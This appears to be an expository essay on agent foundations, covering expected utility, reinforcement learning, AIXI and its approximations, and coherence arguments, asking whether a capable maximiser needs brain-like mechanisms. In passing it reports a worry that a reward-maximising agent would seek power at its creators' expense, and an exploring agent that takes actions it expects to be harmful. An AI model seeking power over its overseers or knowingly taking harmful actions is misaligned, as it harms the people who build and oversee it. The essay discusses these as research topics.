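# Can a capable autonomous utility maximiser be built without brain-like mechanisms?

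## What is claimed, and what "brain-like" can mean

An expected utility maximiser is an idealised decision-maker that assigns a number to every possible result of its actions and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Philosophers and economists use the idea as a standard of rational choice. Agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that studies idealised agents mathematically, also uses it to describe what a very capable machine might be like. This machine has a utility function, a model of the world and a search for the best action, but nothing taken from a brain. Much of the theory proceeds as if people could build such a machine and it would be good at getting things done.

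Suppose someone starts a program on a rented server, gives it a bank account, and fixes a single objective in its code, which is to deliver as many litres of clean drinking water as possible by 2060. The program registers a company, hires engineers, and borrows money. It loses its best supplier, gets sued, and changes its plans when a drought moves prices. It keeps this up for decades without a human assigning it tasks, and does it all at least as well as a good founder with a good staff. Nothing that happens along the way changes its objective. Beren Millidge's *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes this general type of agent, which has a fixed utility function that no feedback can alter, with all the optimising machinery "wrapped around" it.

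### Utility and reward

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, or each possible history of the world, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. For the water company, the rule is simply to count the litres. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took utility to be pleasure or happiness, and in that older sense a machine without feelings would have no utilities. Contemporary decision theorists mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. These preferences need not be selfish or even concern the agent's own condition.

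Actions rarely have certain results, so the agent needs an average. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $O$ is the set of outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. In the encyclopedia's example, someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk, and the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella keeps the walker dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, which has utility 5. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximiser takes the umbrella.

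If the utilities are changed to 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order. But taking the umbrella now comes to 4 and leaving it comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. The decision therefore depends on the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. (Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision.) A water company that only ranked bankruptcy below steady trade and steady trade below a huge success could not decide whether to risk building a second plant.

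Reward is something else, although writers often treat the two as the same, as Millidge openly does. Reward is a number the agent receives as a signal and is trained or designed to collect. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward. The *Introduction* to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject lists the parts of such a system. They include a policy, which is the agent's way of choosing an action in each situation, the reward signal, and usually a value function, which is a learned estimate of the future reward to be expected from a situation. A quarter that the water company spends drilling brings in almost no reward, but a half-finished well can have a high value because good quarters tend to follow. Sutton and Barto consider estimating values the most important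 component of nearly all the algorithms they cover. Values are also much harder to determine than rewards, because the agent receives rewards directly but has to keep re-estimating values from everything it observes.

The remaining part is a world model, an internal means of predicting what follows from an action. It allows model-based planning, in which the agent compares the predicted results of several actions before taking any of them. An agent that lacks a world model has to try actions to find out what they do. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists the same elements and also treats the model as optional.

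How does this connect with expected utility? Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the agent's aim as choosing the policy $\pi$ with the highest

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\,\middle|\,s_0\right]$$

which is the total reward $R$ that the agent can expect if it starts in state $s_0$ and follows $\pi$ until time $T$. Add up the rewards along a history, let the total be that history's utility, and this is one instance of maximising expected utility. The difference lies in what the number is about. The water company's utility function is about water. If the program works for reward instead, somebody has to build a meter that reports the litres, and training pushes the program towards whatever makes the reading go up. Sutton and Barto place the meter outside the agent, with the environment sending the reward. In one of Murphy's diagrams the agent computes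 its own reward by comparing what it has observed with an internal goal. Either way there is a meter, and it can be wrong.

### Doing the sum, or acting as if

Many disagreements about utility maximisers come from switching between two meanings of "maximiser". An explicit maximiser internally computes the expected utilities of possible actions and takes the action with the highest. A behavioural maximiser makes choices that an observer can describe as maximising some utility function, whatever happens inside it.

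Suppose the walker does the umbrella sum once and then pins a card reading "take it" to the door. A household robot that obeys the card makes the same choice as a maximiser, as long as the chance of rain stays the same, but does no arithmetic. For a less trivial example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways of choosing a chess move. A program can search a tree of possible moves and replies, which the paper calls explicit planning, or a trained neural network can propose a move at once, which it calls a form of implicit planning. The tree search plainly does something like the umbrella sum. The network might do something similar in its layers, or it might have learned a great many good habits, and we can't tell which from its moves alone.

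The behavioural meaning is also very easy to satisfy. A robot that does nothing but twitch perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to the rest. The behavioural meaning is informative only with an added condition, for example that the utility function be fairly natural.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) try to supply such a condition. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, roughly the view that having a goal just is being well described as having one, and use it to compare two pools of policies. One pool is picked at random, and the other contains policies that are close to optimal for some randomly chosen reward function. A policy counts as more goal-directed the likelier it is to have come from the second pool. They tested this on 10,000 small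 artificial environments with ten states and four actions each. They found the best policy for half of the environments, assigned random policies to the other half, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, and policies rated more goal-directed did so less. That result is sensible, but these environments are far simpler than a water company.

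The agent in the water company example is an explicit maximiser. This is the interesting kind to ask about, because a behavioural maximiser could have any internal mechanism. Even a human founder with a steady enough purpose might qualify as a behavioural maximiser, so showing that behavioural maximisers can run companies would not show whether a brain is necessary.

### Four senses of "brain-like"

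To be brain-like is to share a mechanism with brains, and brains have several that someone might think essential.

One sense of "brain-like" concerns the material. Brains are made of living cells that signal with electricity and chemistry, and someone might hold that intelligence needs this substrate, or at least hardware that closely imitates it. In this sense, no program on an ordinary chip is brain-like, whatever it computes. Anyone who holds this view needs a reason why the material matters beyond how it is organised.

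"Brain-like" can also refer to the method of learning. Animals get much of their competence from experience, by building models of their surroundings and estimating which situations are worth being in. Sutton and Barto call reinforcement learning the form of machine learning closest to what humans and other animals do. They add that biological learning inspired many of its core algorithms, and that the field has in turn supplied an influential model of parts of the brain's reward system. A system that learns by the same mechanism as animals is brain-like in this sense, even if its programmer came up with the method without knowing any neuroscience.

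Engineers can avoid it by writing the rules by hand or by using what Sutton and Barto call evolutionary methods. These run many fixed policies, keep the ones that collect the most reward along with random variations of them, and repeat, without estimating a value. They say these methods can be effective when the space of policies is small, good policies are easy to find, or there is a lot of time for the search. Running a company may not meet any of these conditions.

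"Brain-like" can also mean having innate drives, which are the things the genome makes rewarding or aversive to an animal, such as food, pain or company, and the emotions that go with them. Drives are more specific than reward. Every reinforcement learner has a reward signal, which its designer can connect to anything, such as litres of water, chess wins or rubbish collected, but an animal's genome sets much of what it finds rewarding. Sutton and Barto describe a man making breakfast who, as he picks a cereal and fetches a bowl, draws on information about his hunger and his tastes in food, whether he notices or not. The water program has no counterpart to his hunger. Someone who thinks drives are essential has to explain what a system would lack without them.

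The last is a living body. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a gazelle calf struggles to its feet minutes after birth and is running at 20 miles an hour half an hour later. It has legs, lungs and a metabolism that will fail if it stops eating. The example combines two possible requirements. An agent might need a body to sense and act with, or it might need a life that it can lose. A mobile robot that stops work to find its charger has a body and, at most, a weak analogue of a life. The formal theory of reinforcement learning requires neither. Its "agent" can be one component of a larger system, such as a controller that monitors a robot's battery, and the rest of the robot is then part of that agent's environment.

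A system can be brain-like in one of these senses and not in the others. For example, a program that runs on ordinary chips and learns chess by playing against itself and estimating the value of positions is brain-like only in how it learns. So the phrase "without brain-like mechanisms" is incomplete until someone specifies which mechanism they mean.

### Definable, possible, practical

The other half of the question, "can it be built", hides three claims of very different strength.

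The weakest claim is that such an agent can be defined mathematically without contradiction. A stronger claim is that it is physically possible, so that some arrangement of matter that obeys the laws of physics and fits inside the universe would behave that way and do it well. The strongest is that people could build it in practice, using methods they could find and the computing, data and time available to them. Each claim implies the weaker ones but not the stronger ones.

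A lookup table shows the gap between defining an agent and building one. We can define an agent that runs the water company from a table with one row for every record of observations it might have made so far, where each row gives the action with the highest expected utility. But if the record holds just 300 yes-or-no observations, the table needs 2^300 rows, or about 2 × 10^90. The observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms, so no one could build the table. A different machine might still make the same choices by working out each action when it needs it, but the definition doesn't help us find that machine.

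Four mechanisms and three strengths give at least twelve claims, and a reasonable person can accept some and reject others. For example, a neuroscientist who studies how rats learn might accept that a water-company maximiser is physically possible on silicon with no drives and no body, because she knows of no physical law against it. She might also accept that people could build one in practice without living neurons, but deny that they could do so without brain-like learning. She thinks nobody will ever write a usable model of customers, courts, pumps and droughts by hand, so the program would have to learn all that, and learn what each situation is worth, much as her rats do. A colleague would not answer this objection by writing down an equation, which she never doubted, or by telling her that machines have no feelings.

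### Where the intuition comes from

The belief that a capable maximiser could do without anything brain-like rests on five grounds.

1. A formal definition already exists, namely AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable definition of an agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, and Millidge can sketch the core of an agent like it in a few lines of Python-style pseudocode.
2. Coherence arguments say, in the summary given by AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), that an entity whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory is liable to lose things it values, as in a money pump, where a string of trades leaves the agent holding what it started with and less money.
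3. Goals seem separable from intelligence, so that in the design Millidge describes, any planner can work with any utility function as long as the two have matching inputs and outputs.
4. Programs that search through moves and look nothing like a brain already maximise, very successfully, in games such as chess.
5. Brains look like one design among many, the one that evolution happened to reach with cells, on a tight energy budget, by small changes to whatever animal came before.

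## AIXI, a reward maximiser defined by an equation

AIXI is the closest thing agent foundations has to a blueprint for a maximiser, although nobody could build one from it. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which combined two older theories to define an agent that has to act without knowing anything in advance. Decision theory covered agents that know how likely each result of their actions is, and Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction covered observers that know nothing in advance and have to predict what comes next.

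### The equation, read from right to left

The agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent outputs an action and gets back a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. For the water company, an action might be a payment or an email, the observation is whatever has arrived in the inbox and the bank account, and the reward is the day's meter reading. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, define the action that AIXI takes at time $t$ by an equation that comes, in shorter notation, to

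$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_n} \sum_{e_n} \Big[\sum_{k=t}^{n} r_k\Big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:n})\,=\,e_{1:n}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_k$ is the action at step $k$, $e_k$ is the percept the agent then receives, and $r_k$ is the reward in that percept. The agent plans as far as step $n$, and $a_{1:n}$ stands for the actions from step 1 to step $n$.

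The equation is easier to read if you start at the right-hand end. Each $q$ is a program for $U$, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Each program is a guess about the whole world outside the agent. It takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the observations and rewards that would come back. All such programs are candidates, from one that outputs the same observation and reward forever to one that simulates an aquifer, a law court and a market in pumps. AIXI's only assumption about the real environment is that a computer could in principle simulate it.

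Each candidate program $q$ has a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and an 11-bit program has half that. A program's weight is also the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. These weights make up the Solomonoff prior (a prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with). Shorter, simpler programs start out more likely than longer, more complicated ones, but every candidate starts with a probability above zero.

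The agent learns through the condition under the last sum, which keeps only the programs that print exactly the percepts the agent has received so far, given the actions it took. A program that gets one bit wrong is permanently excluded. The remaining programs keep their weights, so each has a larger share of the total. This is Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, in the special case where every hypothesis makes definite predictions. Veness and colleagues also give an equivalent equation for environments that involve chance, in which a hypothesis gains or loses share according to the probability it assigned to what happened.

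The rest of the equation describes planning. The square bracket is the sum of the rewards along one imagined future. To its left, maximums and sums alternate, because the agent chooses its own actions but can only average over the percepts that might follow. The calculation can be done backwards from the last step. It finds the best last action for every history that could lead up to it, then averages over the percepts that might have come just before, then finds the best action before those, and so on back to the present. This gives one number for each action available now, and $\arg\max$ picks the action with the highest number. This is the expected-utility sum again, with probabilities that come from the surviving programs.

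### A choice between a river and a well

Suppose that only two programs fit everything the water company has seen, one of 3 bits and one of 5 (real ones would be vastly longer). Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Divide each by the total and they become 0.8 and 0.2. Every day the company can pump either from a river or from an old well, with these rewards:

| Action | 3-bit program (0.8) | 5-bit program (0.2) | Expected reward |
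|---|---|---|---|
| River | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Well | 1 | 10 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 |

With one day left to plan for, AIXI pumps from the river. Then a geological survey arrives in the inbox. The 3-bit program would have printed a different survey, so AIXI rules that program out and the other program's share rises to 1. The well is now worth 10 and the river 4, so AIXI switches to the well.

If no survey arrives but three days are left, AIXI tries the well first, although it expects more reward from the river that day. It can expect 2.8 from the well on the first day, and what it finds there will settle which program is right. On each of the two remaining days it can then expect 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2, because it will know which source is better. The total is 13.2, compared with 12 for three days at the river. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that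 AIXI needs no separate bonus for novelty, and stops exploring once it has little left to learn that would help. An animal might need an innate drive such as curiosity to make it look down the well, but AIXI looks because doing so raises its expected total reward.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI chooses its actions to maximise expected reward averaged over every computable environment, with each environment weighted by the Solomonoff prior. It is therefore true almost by construction that no agent scores higher on this average. AIXI does not do best in every individual environment, and no agent could. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives an example with two worlds. In one, a first action of 1 leads to reward forever and a first action of 0 leads to nothing forever. In the other, the outcomes are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in must choose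 a first action that would earn it no reward in one of them.

A separate guarantee limits AIXI's prediction errors. If the shortest description of the true environment takes $K$ bits, the expected squared error of AIXI's predictions, summed over all time, is at most $K \ln 2$, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit environment. Since AIXI makes infinitely many predictions and the total error is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. The guarantee covers only the consequences of actions AIXI actually takes, so the agent can stay wrong forever about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

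How much this matters depends on the prior, which depends on the choice of machine $U$. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so different machines give different weights. The choice matters little for pure prediction, since switching machines changes the number of errors only by a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can be ruinous for an agent that acts.

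Their main construction is a "dogmatic prior", which gives a lot of weight to a world that looks ordinary as long as the agent behaves in a prescribed way, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. The prescribed behaviour can be anything computable, however silly. An agent that keeps to it never sees evidence against this world, because the world looks the same as it would under the ordinary hypotheses until the first departure. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the ordinary hypotheses have just under 1% of the weight. Then even a departure that would ordinarily earn the maximum reward of 1 has an expected reward of slightly less than 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps to the prescribed behaviour as long as it expects more than 0.01 reward from doing so. If that behaviour predicts only one bit in three correctly, AIXI does too, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

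Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a popular measure of machine intelligence that is exactly the weighted average AIXI maximises. Leike and Hutter conclude that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value when measured with another machine's weights, and that under some weights "do nothing" is almost the most intelligent policy. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter found that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards that policy and punishes its rival.

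How bad is this? Nobody would pick a dogmatic prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter say the machines behind these examples should count as unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine either. Requiring that a good machine be able to imitate a standard one with little extra code doesn't obviously help, since the dogmatic machine in the example above needs only about 7 extra bits to do so. (It also leaves open what the standard machine should be.)

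An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards before it has explored much, so its initial biases can last. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp addresses this by exploring more. Averaged over time, its value approaches the best possible, whatever the machine, but it has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Much of the agent's competence therefore has to come from its prior, and a builder would need a way to get a good one. Animals get part of theirs from evolution. Genewein and colleagues suggest using large amounts of data from interesting sources as a practical remedy.

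### What the definition leaves out and what it assumes

AIXI's equation lacks three of the four brain-like features and shares the fourth, learning, only in part. It does not require neurons or any other particular material. It includes nothing like hunger, fear or the wish for company, and the agent's only goal is to maximise the number in its reward channel. It has an input and an output instead of a body. AIXI learns from experience and reward, as animals do, but it does so by ruling out programs that conflict with its experience. It has no learned value function, because it calculates the value of each situation afresh from the remaining programs. Hutter does not specify how AIXI stores what it knows, and says it would have to learn practical skills such as language and image processing from scratch.

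AIXI's simple definition relies on several assumptions. The agent has unlimited computing power. Someone else supplies its reward, and Hutter pictured people using that reward to dictate what is good and what is wrong. Someone must also choose how far ahead the agent looks, or how steeply it discounts later rewards. A sharp boundary separates the agent from the world, and only actions and percepts cross it.

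Hutter argues that assuming unlimited computation does not assume the whole problem away. It would make perfect chess trivial, he says, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated precisely what those problems are. He proposes AIXI as a way to state them. Veness and colleagues likewise treat AIXI as a standard of optimal behaviour when limits on computation are ignored, and not as an algorithm.

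No computer, however fast, can carry out AIXI exactly, so it isn't an algorithm. To find out which programs reproduce the history, you would have to run them all, and some run forever without printing the next percept. No general procedure can identify those in advance. A computer can still produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nobody could tell when it had settled, and Hutter describes the convergence as extremely slow. As far as anyone knows, no physical device can compute what an ordinary computer can't, so AIXI itself is physically impossible.

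### An agent outside its own world

A program on a rented server is part of the world it acts on. A flood can destroy the server, a rival can copy the code, and the electricity bill depends on how much the program computes. AIXI's definition doesn't account for this. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. AIXI considers only computable worlds, and AIXI itself isn't computable, so none of those worlds can contain it. For the same reason, it can't correctly represent a second AIXI that runs a competing water company.

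An obvious repair is to have each candidate program predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent "joint AIXI", and note that people had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail. They proved that it can fail in about the simplest environment possible, one that gives a reward of 1 when the agent outputs 1 and a reward of 0 when it outputs 0. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the true record of rewards falls to zero.

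The theorem is limited evidence against the repair, because it needs an adversary to choose the actions, and the sequence the adversary chooses can't be computable. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. The original scheme's predicted probabilities also don't quite add up to 1, because some candidate programs stop printing. When Wyeth and Hutter rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the agent learns every deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, even when an adversary chooses the actions. It is an open question whether this result extends to environments that involve chance.

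Wyeth and Hutter favour an older variant that goes further, built on reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. With such an oracle, the agent falls within its own class of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same device for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can expect the copy to choose as it does, so it has a reason to cooperate. These results suggest that embeddedness is a problem with AIXI's particular definition and doesn't prevent a maximiser from being defined. But they still assume unlimited computation, and an agent with limited computation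 would need a theory of when to stop thinking.

### Replacing the reward with a utility function

AIXI maximises its reward signal, even when that differs from the outcome the signal was meant to measure. In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter closed much of this gap in theory with *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their generalised AIXI has a utility function that assigns a number to each possible history of actions and percepts, and the percepts need not include a reward. They were partly motivated by the worry that an agent which maximises an external reward would seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it.

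Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose the agent has a button, and pressing it for the first time at step $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$, so 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility almost exactly. They show that an optimal policy exists under this condition.

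The definition also has to account for candidate programs that stop printing, which can make the probabilities of what comes next sum to less than one. One can treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, in which case the utility function has to cover histories that break off, or as ignorance about what comes next, in which case one assumes the worst. Either reading gives a usable definition. The two agree when rewards are non-negative and can be zero, because the worst continuation of a history then adds zero reward, as death does.

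A human might object that the function still isn't about water, because its inputs are the agent's actions and observations. The litres have to be worked out from invoices, sensor logs and satellite pictures. The agent now does this measuring itself, but somebody still has to specify how observations translate into litres, which is hard. The extension does show that the AIXI construction doesn't depend on reward in particular, and that an expected utility maximiser in the fuller sense can be defined just as exactly.

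### Versions that a computer can run

Hutter's own computable version is AIXItl, where $t$ and $l$ are limits on time and program length. Unlike AIXI, which lists possible worlds, AIXItl lists possible agents. Each candidate is a program of at most $l$ bits that must, within $t$ steps, propose an action and estimate how much reward its policy will bring. AIXItl first searches through all proofs up to a certain length and admits only programs that provably never overestimate this reward. Then, in every cycle, it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

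Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as any program within those limits, if one ranks programs by the estimates that can be justified for them. But its running time is of the order of $2^l \times t$ for every action. A limit of $l = 100$ allows only about twelve characters of text, far too few for a clever program, yet it already gives about $10^{30}$ candidates. Even with a single operation for each candidate, a computer that does $10^{18}$ operations a second would take about 40,000 years to make one decision. Searching through the proofs beforehand takes longer still, because the proofs are typically much longer than the programs.

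AIXItl is also limited because it prefers a program that can prove how well it will do to a better one that can't. Jan Leike's 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes a prior under which AIXItl never takes any action.

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, a more practical approximation of AIXI that handles learning and planning separately. For learning, it replaces the set of all programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent bits. Context tree weighting efficiently averages over all such trees up to a maximum depth, favouring simpler ones. For planning, it replaces the full calculation with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from the learned model and concentrates on the promising branches. With 4 possible actions, 16 possible percepts and ten steps of look-ahead, this avoids going through all $64^{10}$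 futures, or about $10^{18}$.

This agent runs on ordinary hardware. Veness and colleagues tested it on a range of small problems that involve chance and that the agent can only partly observe, and they called the results encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the same agent, claims that the approximation largely preserves AIXI's generality. This is fair in that the method isn't built around any one problem. But a context tree of limited depth can only pick up patterns in the recent past, so the agent couldn't handle a lawsuit that depends on a letter from eight months ago unless the tree reached back that far.

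Planning also takes a lot of computation even in this reduced form. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) compares MC-AIXI-CTW with AIQI-CTW, an agent that uses the same kind of context trees but skips the tree search. With limited computation, AIQI-CTW did better in every experiment. MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance on such problems, but it needs orders of magnitude more computation. These are small tests and don't show that planning is a mistake in general, but they suggest that the part of AIXI that makes it an explicit maximiser is among the first things a designer would want to cut back to save computation.

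### How much this proves

AIXI settles the weakest of the three claims, that a goal-directed agent without emotions, drives or a body is a coherent idea. Its equation defines such an agent, so anyone who thinks the idea is confused has to find the confusion in the equation. AIXI's known faults are that a bad prior makes it perform badly and that the boundary between agent and environment makes it misjudge its own situation, but neither stops it from being a well-defined maximiser.

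Physical possibility is harder to establish from AIXI. MC-AIXI-CTW shows that an explicit maximiser with no neurons or drives can be built, but it is far from able to run a company. AIXItl would be capable if its limits were generous enough, but it would then be too large to fit in the universe. It is also guaranteed only to do as well as the best self-justifying program of its size, so a capable AIXItl presupposes that a capable program already exists to be found.

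AIXItl does not restrict how its candidate programs work internally. Hutter speculates that the programs AIXI and AIXItl produce in realistic environments might contain familiar AI methods, or new ones. By the same reasoning, they might contain learned value estimates or something that works like a drive. If the only programs that can run a company within AIXItl's time and length limits happen to share mechanisms with brains, AIXItl will select one of those. Its definition would then lack brain-like parts only because it omits the hard part, which is how the selected program works.

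Genewein and colleagues say that practical methods that follow from the theory and scale up remain hard to find, and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They add that training a very large network to predict its data can be viewed as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's induction, and that adding explicit planning would roughly follow AIXI's recipe. They regard this resemblance as some support for the current approach, but far from conclusive. Even if they are right, the network's competence would come from what it learned and how it learned it, which AIXI's equation does not specify.

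## Coherence arguments and what they say about an agent's inner workings

AIXI is a maximiser because Hutter defined it as one. People use coherence arguments to support the more general claim that any sufficiently capable agent will behave like a maximiser, whoever built it and however it works inside. If they are right, engineers could build a maximiser without intending to.

### From preferences to a utility function

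In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent with well-ordered preferences behaves as if it had a utility function. The preferences are between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a plan to drill a well is as much a lottery as a raffle ticket is. Write $A \succeq B$ if the agent likes lottery $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $A \succ B$ if it strictly prefers $A$. The lottery $pA + (1-p)C$ yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, lists four axioms, in which $p$ and $q$ lie strictly between 0 and 1:

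1. Completeness: for all $A$ and $B$, either $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$.
3. Continuity: if $A \succ B \succ C$, then there are a $p$ and a $q$ such that $pA + (1-p)C \succ B \succ qA + (1-q)C$. The agent will give up $B$ for a good enough chance of $A$, but not for a poor one.
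4. Independence: if $A \succ B$, then $pA + (1-p)C \succ pB + (1-p)C$ for every $C$ and $p$. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides doesn't reverse a preference.

By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function $U$ makes this true for every pair of lotteries:

$$A \succeq B \iff \sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o) \ge \sum_o P_B(o)\,U(o)$$

Each side is the expected utility of one lottery.

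The water company shows where the numbers come from. It ranks a huge success above steady trade and steady trade above bankruptcy. Continuity (with the other axioms) guarantees that at some chance of success, the company is indifferent between steady trade and a gamble on success or bankruptcy. If that chance is 0.7, then steady trade has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where bankruptcy is 0 and success is 1. A second plant with a 0.8 chance of success and a 0.2 chance of bankruptcy has a utility of 0.8, so the company builds it. Independence allows the 70:30 gamble to replace steady trade wherever it occurs in a more complicated plan. Every plan therefore reduces to a single chance of success, and the company prefers the plan with the highest chance. The 0.7 summarises the company's choices, and the proof doesn't require the company to store it anywhere.

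### How to lose money by going in circles

Why should anyone obey the axioms? The usual answer is that an agent which breaks them can lose money for nothing. Suppose the company prefers pump A to pump B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay £100 to swap a pump for one it prefers. It owns pump C. A dealer makes it three offers:

| Offer | Company holds afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Swap C for B | B | £100 |
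| Swap B for A | A | £200 |
| Swap A for C | C | £300 |

The company ends up with the pump it started with and £300 less. No utility function fits its preferences, since it would need $U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)$. In the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's version, which Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats, someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland, and so spends a lot on taxis.

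The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* draws a sequence of trades like this as a tree, which shows how a company that knows all three offers in advance can avoid exploitation by working backwards. The company knows that it would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with pump C and £300 poorer. It prefers to stop after the first trade, with pump B and £100 poorer, and it also prefers this to keeping C for free. So the simple money pump only works on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Philosophers have designed money pumps that are meant to work on agents that do, and Bales takes Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book to supply them for completeness, transitivity and independence.

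Waste can also show that an agent values goods inconsistently. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than if she had not traded. Alice has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy, here not trading, does better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. Her trades also fit no consistent exchange rate between apples and oranges, and Yudkowsky argues that this kind of inconsistency and dominated strategies go together.

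Omohundro first suggested the argument that applies this to AI, and Yudkowsky developed it. If an agent breaks the axioms, someone can lead it into a sure loss. Capable agents avoid sure losses, because their designers, competitors and perhaps the agents themselves all have reasons to get rid of waste. So capable agents will satisfy the axioms and, by the theorem, behave like expected utility maximisers.

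Yudkowsky adds that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. He thinks this may not matter to an observer, because if a powerful machine intelligence still made some circular choices, humans probably couldn't see them.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), accepts that a powerful agent will look coherent to us, but denies that this tells us much. Take any policy at all. Let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ an action, and define

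$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy maximises this function because it scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less. If the agent's actions can end the game early, the function must also give 0 at every step after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise, the agent might depart once to survive and score more later. The twitching robot is an example of this construction.

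The theorem can have content and still be consistent with any single observed history, because most of its axioms concern probabilities and an observer who watches one history unfold sees no lotteries. The only remaining requirement is that preferences between histories be transitive, and the observer can meet it by ranking the history that occurred above all others.

Under this construction, even an agent caught in a money pump can be interpreted as coherent. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may have wanted a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, in which case it got exactly what it wanted for three pence.

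Shah argues against inferring goal-directed behaviour (roughly, behaviour that looks aimed at some result) from intelligence alone. He leaves open that humans might build goal-directed agents for other reasons, such as their usefulness.

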